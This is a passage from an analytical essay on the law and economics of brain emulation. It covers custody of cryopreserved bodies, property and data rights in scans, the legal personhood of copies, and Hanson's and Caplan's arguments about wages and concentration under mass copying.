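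A buyer could avoid the problem by taking over the custodian and leaving the bodies where they are. If Tomorrow Biostasis had new shareholders, for example, it would still be the same company with the same contracts. A nonprofit like Alcor has no shares to sell, but new directors could change its policies, and the organization can assign its contracts.

The trade in donated bodies suggests that legal limits on sale do not always protect donors. States allow brokers to charge "reasonable" fees for storing and transporting body parts, and critics quoted by Leshem say this has produced a poorly regulated market. MedCure's *Body Donation form* (2023) asks donors to protect both the company and "specimen end-users" from certain legal claims, so the company expects other organisations to receive the parts. In Arizona, where Alcor is based, a broker called Biological Resource Center supplied donated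 bodies for US Army blast tests without the donors' consent. In 2019 a jury awarded $58 million to ten families in a lawsuit over the broker's treatment of donated bodies. Cryonics custodians have a very different aim and members who watch them closely, but they receive bodies under the same kind of law.

New legislation could change who controls preserved bodies. France requires burial or cremation, and a similar law elsewhere could force a custodian to move its patients abroad or give them up. A government that wanted emulations could instead authorise research on long-dead people, citing public benefit much as nineteenth-century lawmakers did when they gave unclaimed bodies to anatomists. The law might also recognise preserved people as alive. Bridge doubts that anyone could donate their living body to Alcor, so this change would undermine the main basis of its custody. The patient might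 then gain a guardian with a duty to protect them.

Finally, someone could simply take the bodies. Most US states punish grave robbery as a separate crime rather than as theft, so the charge for taking bodies from a storage tank might depend on the wording of the local statute. Mullock and Romanis argue that English law should treat taking a preserved body as theft. They also cite a dispute in Russia between a divorced couple over the frozen bodies at the custodian KrioRus. Prosecution would come too late to prevent the main harm, because a thief would need the brain only until it had been scanned.

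### What the preserved person can enforce

A custodian's rights over its patients fall short of full ownership. An American custodian with a valid gift has strong rights to keep the body and exclude other people, including relatives. It has no clear right to sell the body, and the purpose of the gift should limit how it uses the body. In England, the custodian may have a property right based on skilled work, but no court has tested this for a cryopreserved body.

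In practice, the custodian's control can come close to ownership. Alcor's terms let it stop preserving a member at its own discretion, even against the member's stated preferences, unless it is guilty of wilful misconduct. They also limit its total liability to the amount the member paid or owed, require disputes to be arbitrated in Arizona and give third parties no rights.

The preserved person cannot enforce the contract, because the dead cannot sue. In England their estate could enforce it, but an estate normally ends once the executor has distributed the property. Mullock and Romanis think a court would probably order only a refund or a price reduction, so the custodian risks very little by breaking the contract. The estate might also claim for the lost chance of revival, much as an actress once claimed for the lost chance of winning a beauty contest after she missed the final, where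 her odds were 12 in 50. But they conclude that the chance of revival is currently too speculative to be worth more than nominal damages. The first successful emulation could make that chance much easier to value and expose custodians to serious claims.

State attorneys general can take action against charities that misuse their assets, and a custodian that sold copies of its patients would be an obvious target. But families who sue over donated bodies do not always succeed. In 1996, relatives accused the University of California, Los Angeles, of cremating thousands of donors together with laboratory animals and medical waste, and sending the ashes to landfill. They lost, partly because they lacked admissible evidence.

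A trust would give a member better protection, because a trustee has a duty to act for the beneficiary and can go to court. Moritz College of Law (2024) describes how the lawyer Mark House began developing "cryonic suspension trusts" after working on the contested estate of a preserved man. These trusts deal with a person's money. The *Biostasis* column suggests also placing the body in trust for the revived patient, while the custodian continues to look after it. This would work only if the law treated the body as property. The column also assumes that an uploaded patient would have one recognised successor, but if there were several thousand copies, it is unclear which one that would be.

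If no trust exists, a relative is the person most likely to object to an unauthorised scan, but after a hundred years in storage, a patient may have no living relative who knows the body exists.

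## Who would own a brain scan and the copies run from it

Scanning a stored brain would produce sections of tissue and a data file, and running the file would produce a working copy of the person. Different law applies to the tissue, the file and the copy. A custodian might have a good claim to the tissue while a scanning company held the file and another company ran copies on its own servers. The custodian's rights in the body would not automatically give it any say over the file or the copies.

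### Tissue that became a product

Courts have already dealt with human tissue that someone turned into a product and copied. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California took the facts from John Moore's complaint, which it had to assume was true at that stage. Moore had leukaemia, and surgeons at UCLA removed his spleen in 1976. His doctor, David Golde, had arranged beforehand to take part of the spleen for research but did not tell him. Golde used Moore's cells to create a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and the university patented it in 1984. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company. That company and a drug maker agreed to pay him and the university at least $440,000.

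Moore sued for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. The court rejected this claim. It knew of no case in which a patient had kept enough of an interest in removed cells to sue for conversion, and it held that the patented cell line was "factually and legally distinct" from the cells in Moore's body. The judges also worried that, because conversion does not require fault, a scientist who ordered the cells from a repository could be liable without knowing that anything was wrong.

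The court did let Moore sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests. Golde had a duty to disclose them because he was Moore's physician, but the university and the companies had no such duty of their own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *John Moore, 56; Sued to Share Profits From His Cells*, Moore later accepted what he called a "token" settlement from UCLA, which covered his legal fees. Andrews (2025), a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting Moore, reports in *Skin in the Game* that Moore's cells are still on sale at $708 an order.

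Justice Broussard, who disagreed with part of the ruling, pointed out that if another company had stolen the cells from UCLA's laboratory, it would clearly have been liable for conversion. An institution that holds tissue can therefore be better protected than the person the tissue came from.

Henrietta Lacks's family has had more success with a different argument. In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical tumour without her knowledge, which became the first human cells to reproduce indefinitely in a laboratory. In 2021 her estate sued the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit without paying for it. This claim did not require the estate to prove that Lacks still owned the cells.

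Thermo Fisher settled with Henrietta Lacks' estate in 2023. *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, 2026) reports a second settlement, in a case where the estate had asked for all of Novartis's net profits from the cell line. *Henrietta Lacks*, a page by the estate's law firm, Seeger Weiss, reports a third settlement, with the drug company Viatris, and lists a case against Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical as still active. All three settlements are confidential, so the public does not know how much the companies paid.

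The settlements set no precedent, but the Ultragenyx case has produced some rulings. The ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells* reports that the judge found the estate had pleaded every element of its claim, including that the company knew it was benefiting from Lacks. In the U.S. District Court's *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2025), the same judge refused to decide the case for the company on the written claims alone. Smith's *Henrietta Lacks* (2026) describes the family's original claim as partly one of restitution for wrongs, which lets a victim recover the profits someone made by wronging them. If courts accept this argument, a company that ran copies knowing the original person had never consented could lose its profits. But the money would probably go to the person's estate, and the company might be able to keep running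 the copies.

Courts may also be more willing to compensate people for their work than for their tissue. Andrews represented Dan Greenberg, whose children had Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder. Greenberg recruited other families and raised money for a geneticist, who then patented the gene without telling him. A federal judge dismissed the families' property claim but let them sue for unjust enrichment because they had put time and resources into the research. Cryonics members who helped fund research on revival might have a similar claim, though their estates would have to bring it.

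A brain scan differs from a cell line in several ways that should help the person scanned. Moore compared his cells to a celebrity's likeness, which California law already protected. The court rejected the comparison because the companies wanted the cells for making lymphokines, proteins that are the same in everyone. A scan of an engineer would be valuable because the engineer's brain contains things that other people's brains do not. The court also relied on the patent, which rewarded the skill needed to keep human cells growing outside the body. A good scan is supposed to add nothing to what it copies, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent natural human DNA just by isolating it. Finally, the worry about innocent users seems weaker for a mind, because anyone who ran a copy could ask it whether it had agreed to the work.

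Even so, Lacks's estate reached its first settlement 72 years after doctors took her cells. Laboratories all over the world were using the cells by then, and a brain scan could spread much faster.

### Rights in the data file

Low, Wan and Wu, in *The Future of Machines*, note that most legal systems do not recognise property in information, and argue that "owning" data is only a metaphor for controlling it. The Lacks family's experience fits this view. In 2013 researchers in Germany published the genome of Henrietta Lacks's cells, and her relatives complained that it might reveal their own risks of disease. The researchers took it down, and the US National Institutes of Health agreed that research it funded would be reviewed before using the data. The family got some control over the data by agreement, without having to prove that it owned the cells.

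A legislature could give people ownership of their brain scans. Florida passed a law that made genetic test results the "exclusive property" of the person tested, although the judge in Greenberg's case declined to apply it. Without such a law for scans, the parties would have to rely on several narrower rights.

| Law | What it might protect | Who could use it | After the scanned person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
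| US copyright | The emulation software, but probably not the scan | The software's author or their employer | Continues for decades |
| EU database right | The scan as a collection of data | Whoever invested in making it | Lasts 15 years from completion |
| Trade secrecy | A scan that the holder keeps secret | The holder | Continues while the scan stays secret |
| EU data protection | Data about a living person | That person | Ends, unless a member state extends it |
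| Digital replica laws | Voice and likeness | The person, then their heirs | Lasts 70 years in California and at least 10 in Tennessee |

Copyright requires originality, not just effort. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a US appeals court refused copyright in detailed digital models of Toyota's cars because the models only reproduced the cars. On that reasoning, the more faithful a brain scan is, the harder it would be to claim copyright in it.

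Trade secrecy would probably be more useful to a company. It could protect a scan for a century or more, as long as the company took reasonable steps to keep the scan secret. If the scan leaked, the company could sue the thief but could not make it secret again. Trade secrecy would do nothing for the person scanned.

Data protection law would give the person more control, but mainly while they were alive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the dead, although member states can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Without such a rule, a volunteer for a destructive scan would lose their rights over the data at about the moment the file was created. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 to protect "neural data", but they define it as information from measuring nervous system activity. A scan of a dead brain records structure,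 so it may not count. The scan might also contain memories of living relatives and colleagues, who could have privacy claims of their own.

Digital replica laws often apply after a person's death, because lawmakers wrote them partly to stop companies from recreating dead performers. But they protect how a person looks and sounds, so they probably wouldn't cover an emulated accountant with a new name, a generic voice and no face, even if the copy had all of the original's skills.

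The rights most likely to survive the person's death therefore either belong to the company or do not cover what makes a mind valuable. Stopping a company from running a scan would probably require a contract, a new law or a ruling that the copy itself has rights.

### Whether a copy is a thing or a person

A running copy would probably count as software at first, and whoever controlled it could sell it or switch it off. Low and colleagues see no moral basis for treating today's AI systems as legal persons. They also object on practical grounds that a company could use an artificial person to shield its assets from people it had harmed, and that criminal law would lose much of its force because it works by deterring the humans involved.

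The moral point is much weaker for an emulation of a human being, but the practical objections still have some force. A company might give dangerous work to copies that owned nothing, so that anyone they injured could not recover damages. However, employers are already liable for much of the harm their employees cause at work, and a court could apply the same rule to copies. Punishment is a harder problem, because an employer could replace an imprisoned copy from a saved state within minutes.

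Existing law gives a copy little protection. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery, but when campaigners used it to sue on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, a federal judge ruled in 2012 that it protects only humans. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, so a copy there would first have to show that it was not AI. The economist Bryan Caplan expects that most people will not see emulations as human and that legal systems will adopt the same view.

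However, the law does not require a person to be human. *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds*, a series of posts about how existing US law might apply to digital minds, starts from an old definition of a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Companies meet this definition, although nobody thinks they are conscious. Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013) considers the legal implications of granting personhood to both emulations and AI.

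In *Do Androids Dream?*, a 2011 law review article, Hubbard argues that an entity that passes a test of its capacities should have a right to own itself unless there is a very good reason to refuse. To pass, it must be able to interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication. It must also have a sense of itself, care about achieving its own plan for its life, and be able to live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. The argument draws on John Locke, who based human equality on capacities that people share.

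A faithful emulation would pass the test almost automatically, because the original person would. Failed or damaged emulations are harder cases. The test could also give owners an incentive to edit a copy until it no longer cared about its own plans, because it might then fail and remain property. A law based on capacities would probably need a separate rule against removing them.

Recognising a copy as a person would not settle whether it was the same legal person as the original. If a court recognised a thousand copies of a dead woman as people, they could not all inherit her house or resume her marriage, and the court might decide that none of them could.

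The copy's status would also affect who owned its work. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin note that the US Copyright Office registers only works created by human beings. A Chinese court found that articles written by an AI system could have copyright, but gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind the system. An owner of emulated novelists might profit more under the Chinese approach, because in the United States anyone might be free to copy the novels.

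### Hanson's four statuses

Hanson describes four legal positions an emulation might be in. It might be illegal, it might be someone's property, it might be free and rent the hardware it runs on, or it might be free and start life in debt for the cost of its creation.

| Status | Who decides what work the copy does | Who keeps any pay above its costs |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | A hidden operator | The operator |
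| Owned | The owner | The owner |
| Free, renting hardware | The copy | The copy |
| Free, in debt | Mostly the copy | The lender until the copy repays the loan, then the copy |

The line between slave and free worker is less clear in practice. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson notes that slaves with complex jobs often had some control over their work and could keep part of what they earned, because such jobs depend on motivation. Some eventually bought their freedom. He also thinks ordinary workers become more like these slaves the harder it is for them to change jobs. A free copy that could run only on one company's hardware would be in a similar position.

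Hanson claims that his main economic conclusions barely depend on copies' legal status. His 1994 essay had already predicted rapid copying, falling wages and rising total wealth. To see why this might be so, suppose that a copy costs $10 a year to run and can earn $100, the figures he uses in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. An owner would want more copies because each would bring in another $90. A lender would want to finance more for the same reason, and a free copy could make another that could pay its own rent. As the number of copies grew, competition would push pay down towards $10.

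The argument holds even if most people are unwilling to be copied. If 999 of every 1,000 good engineers refused, employers could fill vacancies with copies of the one who agreed. This makes the claim fairly convincing for both owned and free copies, as long as the law lets a willing person make as many copies as they like.

A ban on emulations could work for years, at least in countries that enforced it, because an early emulation might need thousands of advanced chips, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Hanson argues that keeping emulations' pay well above the cost of running them would tempt people to make hidden copies and torture them into working, and that the authorities might have to inspect every object that could contain a computer. This may be right once emulations are cheap.

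Legal status would greatly affect who holds power, even if it barely changed wages. At Hanson's figures, a million copies would earn $90 million a year more than they cost to run. An owner would receive all of that money, whereas free copies without debts could save it, give it away or use it to campaign for their rights.

When pay fell to $10, this surplus would disappear, but the owner would still control a million workers who could not resign. The owner could order them to write propaganda or design weapons, even if the work made no profit. An employer of copies who could resign would have to persuade them to do such work, and some might refuse or warn the public. We can therefore infer little from Hanson's economic argument about whether copying would concentrate political or military power.

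Freeing the copies would also give power to whoever owned the computers they ran on. If a copy lost its job and could not pay rent on its hardware, the owner could shut it down. If only a few companies had suitable data centres, they would have a great deal of influence over copies they did not own.

Voting rights are another difficulty. If every free copy could vote, a rich candidate could win an election by paying for a million copies of a loyal supporter. But denying copies the vote would leave a large part of the workforce with no say in the laws that governed it. Hubbard limits the argument to self-ownership and leaves wider political rights open.

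### Whether a person can bind their copies

A company that wanted to avoid these disputes would probably ask people to agree to copying before their scans. There is a reasonable case for relying on this consent, because a copy starts with the same values as the person who was scanned and may remember agreeing. If Hanson's contract lawyer carefully considered an offer in the morning, a copy started that afternoon would probably still think it was a good one.

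However, the lawyer who signed might receive a fee and go home, while the copy owed money for its hardware and had to do the work. Their interests would conflict even though their personalities were identical. The lawyer might not have thought hard enough about what it would be like to be the copy, especially if she expected to be the one who went home.

Whether the agreement was binding would depend on the copy's legal status. If the copy were a new person, it would not be a party to the contract, and parents cannot sell their children's future labour. If it were legally the same person as the original, the contract might bind it, but courts do not normally order people to carry out personal work. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that had helped the state convict workers who quit while owing their employers money. A lender could sue a copy that stopped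 working but could not lawfully force it to continue, although the threat of eviction might keep it working without a court order.

If the copy were property, only the original person's consent would matter. Marinotti and Lubin discuss this possibility through *Upload*, a television comedy in which a dying man on a hospital trolley accepts a company's terms and gives up his legal personhood. They argue that unequal bargaining power alone would not defeat such a contract in California, because the terms would also have to be unfairly harsh. A court that did not regard copies as people might not count their mistreatment as harsh.

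Advance directives in medicine offer a better model. A patient can sign one to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, but they can usually change their mind while they are still competent. Similarly, the original's consent might be enough to start a copy, but the running copy would be awake and able to decide for itself, so it should be free to refuse once it understood its situation.

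The original consent would also need to be specific. Under a 2024 California law, some contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica are unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to represent them. The law covers only voice and likeness, but if a similar rule applied to minds, a cryonics member's general gift of their body for research would be far too vague to meet it.

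"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm in the style of an encyclopedia article, describes how consent to one scan could lead to a complete loss of control over it. A scientist volunteers for the first successful scan and initially has some say over its use, but courts eventually decide he has no right to control it. His scan spreads around the world, and operators develop standard ways of getting the copies to cooperate.

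Someone who held a template might also be able to obtain consent dishonestly. They could start a copy, offer it a job and delete it if it refused, then try again with a different offer. If one copy in a thousand agreed, the holder could save its state and use it as the new template. Later copies would remember agreeing and would truthfully say so, but asking them would not reveal that 999 earlier copies had refused.

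## What mass copying does to wages and who collects the gains

If firms could copy skilled workers whenever employers wanted more, skilled labour would become a manufactured good. Hanson expects its price to fall towards the cost of production, as prices usually do when many firms can make the same thing. For a copy, that cost is mostly computing. The emulation subsistence wage is pay that only just covers it.

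When mass copying lowers pay, the owner of a template whose copies fill a whole profession might earn a fortune or nothing, depending mainly on whether anyone else has a template nearly as good.

### From high pay to subsistence

Owners and lenders would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. In Hanson's example, a copy costs $10 a year and can earn $100. Each new copy would have to find clients who were unwilling to pay the old price, so pay would drop slightly for everyone in the profession. Copying would stop once another copy would earn no more than its computing cost.

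In the Extropy essay, Hanson accepts that pay would stop falling if no capable person thought a copy's life worth living at a lower wage, but he doubts that this would last. He expects it to break down because lenders would look for the few capable people who asked for the least, and those people would make up more of the workforce with every round of copying. A profession would need only enough of these people that they could not agree to hold out for higher pay.

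In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divides the wage for each job into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. With millions of copies, training adds very little to each one's wage. The extra for competition could be much larger if good templates are rare.

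In his book, Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and developers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. A copy that cost $20,000 a year to run might earn as much as $80,000.

The cost of a copy's work also depends on how much of its time it spends working. A copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware all day. If its employer ended it after eight hours and started a fresh copy, each hour of work would cost a third as much. Competition would push pay towards this lower cost, at least in jobs where workers do not need to remember the day before.

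### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the argument into a standard growth model. It covers any machine that can replace a human worker, including an emulation. Total output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output Y responds to each input. Hanson assumes they add up to less than one, so doubling every input would less than double output. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L.

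While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero and pay is αY/H, which rises with output per person. Ordinary computers raise human pay during this period by making people more productive.

Once machine workers become worth building, investors divide their money between them and ordinary computers until both bring the same return. If a computer costs P, the interest rate is I and computer prices are falling at the rate d, the wage is:

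wage = P × (I + d)

An emulated worker's pay has to cover the interest on its computer and the computer's loss of value. If computer prices halve every two years, the computer loses value at a rate of about 35% a year, so at 5% interest a $50,000 computer has to bring in about $20,000 a year. As long as interest rates stay constant, the wage halves every two years along with the price of computers. A human doing the same job earns the same wage, which could fall below what a human needs to live on.

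The model also gives a steady growth rate for output, g:

g = (a + α*h + γ*d) / (1 − β − γ*)

Here a is the growth rate of technology and h is the growth rate of the human population. The exponent α* covers work that only humans do, and γ* covers everything that computers do. If machines take over all human work, α* falls to zero and γ* rises to α + γ. Growth then depends much more on the rapid fall in computer prices and not at all on the slow increase in the number of human workers.

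Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The table shows the results, plus one extra case, α* = 0.20, calculated from the same formula.

| Exponent on human-only work (α*) | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no machine workers) | 4.3% | 16 years |
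| 0.20 | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| 0 (machines can do every job) | 45% | 18 months |

In the last case, the number of machine workers would double about every ten months. Output would grow more slowly, so output per worker and pay would both fall.

These growth rates are very sensitive to the assumptions. If computer prices halved every four years instead of two, growth in the last case would be about 25%. Hanson also assumes that investors can build new capital instantly and that it never wears out, and he doesn't include land or raw materials as separate inputs. On the other hand, he keeps the rate of technical progress fixed, and growth would be much faster if progress sped up with experience.

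In a more gradual version, machines take over one type of job after another, and humans keep the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage. Each newly automated job makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so human pay can rise for a long time before it falls. The change could then come quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Rising pay early on would therefore be poor evidence that pay would not fall later.

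Other economists have found similar results for AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages converge to the opportunity cost of computing resources, meaning what those resources could earn in their best other use. In *AGI Scenarios*, once automation passes a threshold, labour stops being scarce and wages drop sharply, even though humans still have to do some tasks. Trammell and Korinek are less certain about wages. They expect full automation to raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, but a small share of a much larger total could still mean higher wages. Whether wages rise or fall depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the kind of technical progress. Hanson's wage result is most convincing where copies can do the whole job and factories can easily make more computers.

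### One profession, with and without a rival

Suppose a profession has 1 million human workers who earn $100,000 each, and someone owns a template whose copies are equally good and cost $20,000 a year each to run. The elasticity of demand is 2, so a 1% cut in price leads employers to buy about 2% more work. At a price of p dollars a year, they want 1 million × (100,000/p)² workers. For simplicity, assume that all the human workers leave for other jobs as pay falls.

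If one company owns the only template, it can choose the price. The most profitable price is $40,000. The company would then run 6.25 million copies, each bringing in $20,000 more than it costs, and make $125 billion a year. At $50,000 it would run 4 million copies and make $120 billion a year, and at $30,000 it would run 11.1 million and make $111 billion.

If anyone could copy the same template, competing firms would undercut each other until the price fell from $40,000 to $20,000. Employers would then use 25 million copies, four times as many as before, and the template's owner would earn nothing.

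A second template could have almost the same effect, even if the law fully protected both owners. Suppose a rival scans someone else, and the first template is only 3% more productive. The rival can cut its price to $20,000 without losing money. The first owner can then charge only about $20,600, because employers would not pay more than 3% extra for work that is 3% better.

The two owners might compete less fiercely. If their templates were equally good and each owner chose how many copies to run, taking the other's number as given, the price would settle at about $26,700. If the owners agreed to act as one seller, they could return to $40,000 and split the $125 billion.

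| Who can supply copies | Price per worker | Copies | Template owners' annual profit | Buyers' annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $40,000 | 6.25 million | $125 billion | $150 billion |
| Two equal owners, each limiting numbers | $26,700 | 14 million | $94 billion in total | $275 billion |
| Two owners undercutting each other, one template 3% better | $20,600 | 23.6 million | $14 billion | $385 billion |
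| Anyone | $20,000 | 25 million | $0 | $400 billion |

The last column measures how much better off buyers are than when they paid $100,000 per worker, including the value of extra work they could not afford before. The human workers lose $100 billion a year in pay, minus whatever they earn in their next jobs.

Legal title to a mind is therefore worth a great deal only while that mind has no close substitutes. A custodian with clear title to a brilliant engineer's brain might still earn little from it if living engineers of similar ability were volunteering for scans. An ordinary AI system that could do the same work would also hold the price down. But a law that banned new scans and left existing templates in use would protect the templates' owners from most of this competition.

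The cost of scanning could discourage a rival. Nobody would spend $1 billion on a second template if they expected the price to fall to $20,000 as soon as it was ready. But employers could pay for the scan themselves. In the example, they would gain about $235 billion a year from a second template only 3% worse than the first, so they would recover the cost of the scan within two days.

Even a slightly better template can be worth a lot at this scale, since its owner still makes $14 billion a year. Hanson estimates the size of this advantage in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of his book. If developers could choose from 10 billion people, and productivity varied as wages do now, the best person at a task would be four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. Hanson thinks the real gap could be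 larger, because extreme ability may be less evenly spread than the calculation assumes. He also expects the best few groups of copies to coordinate somewhat on pay.

### Who collects the money instead

With free competition, employers in the example spend $500 billion a year on copies. Hanson expects copies to spend about as much on renting hardware as on the energy and cooling to run it. About $250 billion would therefore go to owners of computers and a similar amount to suppliers of power and cooling. Much of this would cover the cost of chips, buildings and fuel, so it would not be profit.

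A shortage of computers would make them far more profitable to own. Suppose many people own good templates but there are only enough computers to run 6.25 million copies. Employers would still be willing to pay $40,000 for each worker. The template owners would compete for computers until the rent per copy reached $40,000, and the hardware owners would collect the extra $125 billion. They would lose this extra income as factories built more computers, unless they could stop new factories from opening.

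Emulation software could be another source of profit. If only one company had software that could run a brain scan, it could charge a licence fee of $20,000 per copy and collect the same $125 billion, however many templates there were. The software would be a much better asset than a template, because it would be necessary in every profession, while a template is useful mainly in the jobs that one person does well. In his 2008 post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson suggests that the leading developer might make "many trillions more in profits" than its competitors. This is consistent with templates being worth little, since the leader's advantage would be its method of making cheap emulations.

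Shulman applied similar reasoning to the workers in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a post from the same debate. Even the most productive emulations might capture little of the wealth they produced. Investors could choose among several people to scan and several emulations to train, and hardware owners could rent to anyone. A worker who demanded a large share would lose the job to a slightly less able one who asked for less. Shulman concluded that copies would live near subsistence unless they also owned capital, and that a copy with savings would earn no higher return than any other investor.

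This argument is strong when many people have similar ability, but weaker for someone whose nearest rival is far behind. A free emulation that controlled its own copying could keep the $125 billion, like the sole owner in the example, but it would have to stop its copies from competing with each other. Hanson suggests in an early essay that families of copies might jointly decide their numbers for this reason.

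In Shulman's account, investors who pay for training would have to keep spending to stay ahead. He gives the example of millions of copies of Alice, a programmer skilled in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, can do the same work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their computing and face eviction, meaning the hardware owner shuts them down. They might resist politically or by force. The investor who paid for Bob's training would earn a return only until someone trained a better replacement.

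City land could become more valuable too. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson predicts that most copies would live in a few huge, dense cities, because they could meet in virtual offices without causing traffic. He expects raw materials and land in general to remain plentiful for some time. But sites in those cities would be scarce from early on, and their owners could raise rents as the surrounding economy grew.

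Buyers do best in the example when there is competition, but not all buyers would be ordinary consumers. A hospital that bought cheap surgical work might cut its prices or keep the savings, depending on how much competition it faced. If emulations did most of the work in the economy, they would also be among the main customers.

### Why a few people's copies could fill most jobs

Fierce competition between templates would not produce a varied workforce. One reason is that a developer has to pay for training only once. Suppose the profession in the example needed a year of retraining. Teaching all 25 million copies separately would take $500 billion of computing. An employer could instead train one copy for $20,000 in computing, plus the cost of lessons, and replace the others with copies of the graduate. Even if training that one copy cost $1 billion, it would add only $40 per worker.

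A small difference in ability makes little difference to pay, but over time it could decide which person's copies do nearly all the work. If one person's copies are 1% more productive than another's, an employer who uses them can afford to pay about 1% more for the computers they run on, so it can outbid employers who use the other person's copies whenever hardware comes up for rent.

In his book, Hanson estimates that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. In an earlier post, *The Future of Inequality*, he expected most copies to come from a few hundred clans, and he compared clans to brands. In data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, a few brands held most of the market in most categories, but none held more than 75%. He doubted any clan would make up more than a third of all emulations.

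These are rough guesses, and the comparison with brands is not very close. A food company has to build another factory to increase production, but any owner of a suitable computer could run another copy of a leading template, which might allow even greater concentration. On the other hand, workers who all think alike may miss the same mistakes, and Hanson accepts in his 1994 essay that large families of copies could be at a disadvantage in creative work. Employers might also avoid relying on a single template in case it had a serious flaw.

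Ownership of the templates, software and hardware would be a better guide to whether copying had concentrated economic power than the number of people the workers were copied from. Hanson mentions that some emulations might be "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. Copies of one such person could fill an entire profession without making anyone rich. A single company could also own the templates of 1,000 very different people and collect the profits from all of them.

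Even large total wages would not make a clan rich. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of the world's income in an emulation economy, with most workers earning similar amounts. But a copy on subsistence pay would pay nearly all of its wage to whoever supplied its hardware and power, so a clan could have a billion members and very little capital.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan criticised Hanson's economics in a 2016 review on Econlib. His strongest objection was to the claim that the economy could double every month or faster. Hanson based this partly on the pattern of past jumps in growth and partly on how quickly machines can produce more machines. One 3D printer could make about half of its own parts in three days, and Hanson estimated that machine shops and factories could produce machines like their own in one to three months. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks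 would get in the way, including zoning, other regulation and shortages of key resources. If emulations were bad at even one essential task, he argued, humans would have to do it at their usual speed.

Hanson's main answer is that factories could make workers as fast as they made machines. Today, extra machines add less and less to output because there are too few skilled people to use them, and copying would remove that limit. He also told io9 that places with favourable rules would soon outgrow the rest. Caplan had already pointed out that even the most welcoming places have plenty of regulation.

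Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate, while Hanson forecasts that the economy would double monthly. In Hanson's growth model, growth roughly doubles when the exponent on human-only work falls from 0.25 to 0.20, meaning machines have taken over a fifth of labour's role. Caplan's estimate seems too low if emulations can do almost any job, although the model leaves out zoning and scarce materials. Monthly doubling seems much too fast for the reasons Caplan gives. Wages could fall without such rapid growth. If factories were slow to build computers, pay would fall more slowly and hardware owners would make large profits for longer.

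Bill Woolsey, a reader of the review, asked what an economy that doubled every month would produce. Hanson answered that it would mostly make what emulations need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. The economy could therefore grow very quickly by adding machines and workers, while living standards improved much less.

Caplan also objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised, arguing that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. The two economists agree on most of the substance. In another Econlib post, Caplan reports that they both expected humans to live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to survive. But this is a claim about humans as a group, and it would be true even if a thousand families owned everything.

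Caplan also disputes Hanson's assumption that emulations would behave much like ordinary people, because he expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If Caplan is right, wages would probably fall faster, since such workers would ask for very little. Hanson's book already predicts that copies would be workaholics. In the comments on Caplan's review, he wrote that controlling workers is not always easy, and compared it to the limited control that shareholders have over public companies.

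Caplan doubts that human owners would keep their wealth if emulations were as independent as Hanson describes. Emulations could live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a human year would be about 40%. This figure assumes about 100 generations a year and a risk that never falls. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and financial system. If he is wrong, human investors would not keep their gains for long.

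### People who own no capital

In the worked example, a human accountant with no savings could still earn $20,000 a year by working for the same price as a copy. If computing costs halved every two years, the same job would pay $10,000 after two years and $5,000 after four. Cheap goods would help, but the accountant would still need food and housing, and some of those costs might rise if copies and their owners wanted the same land and energy.

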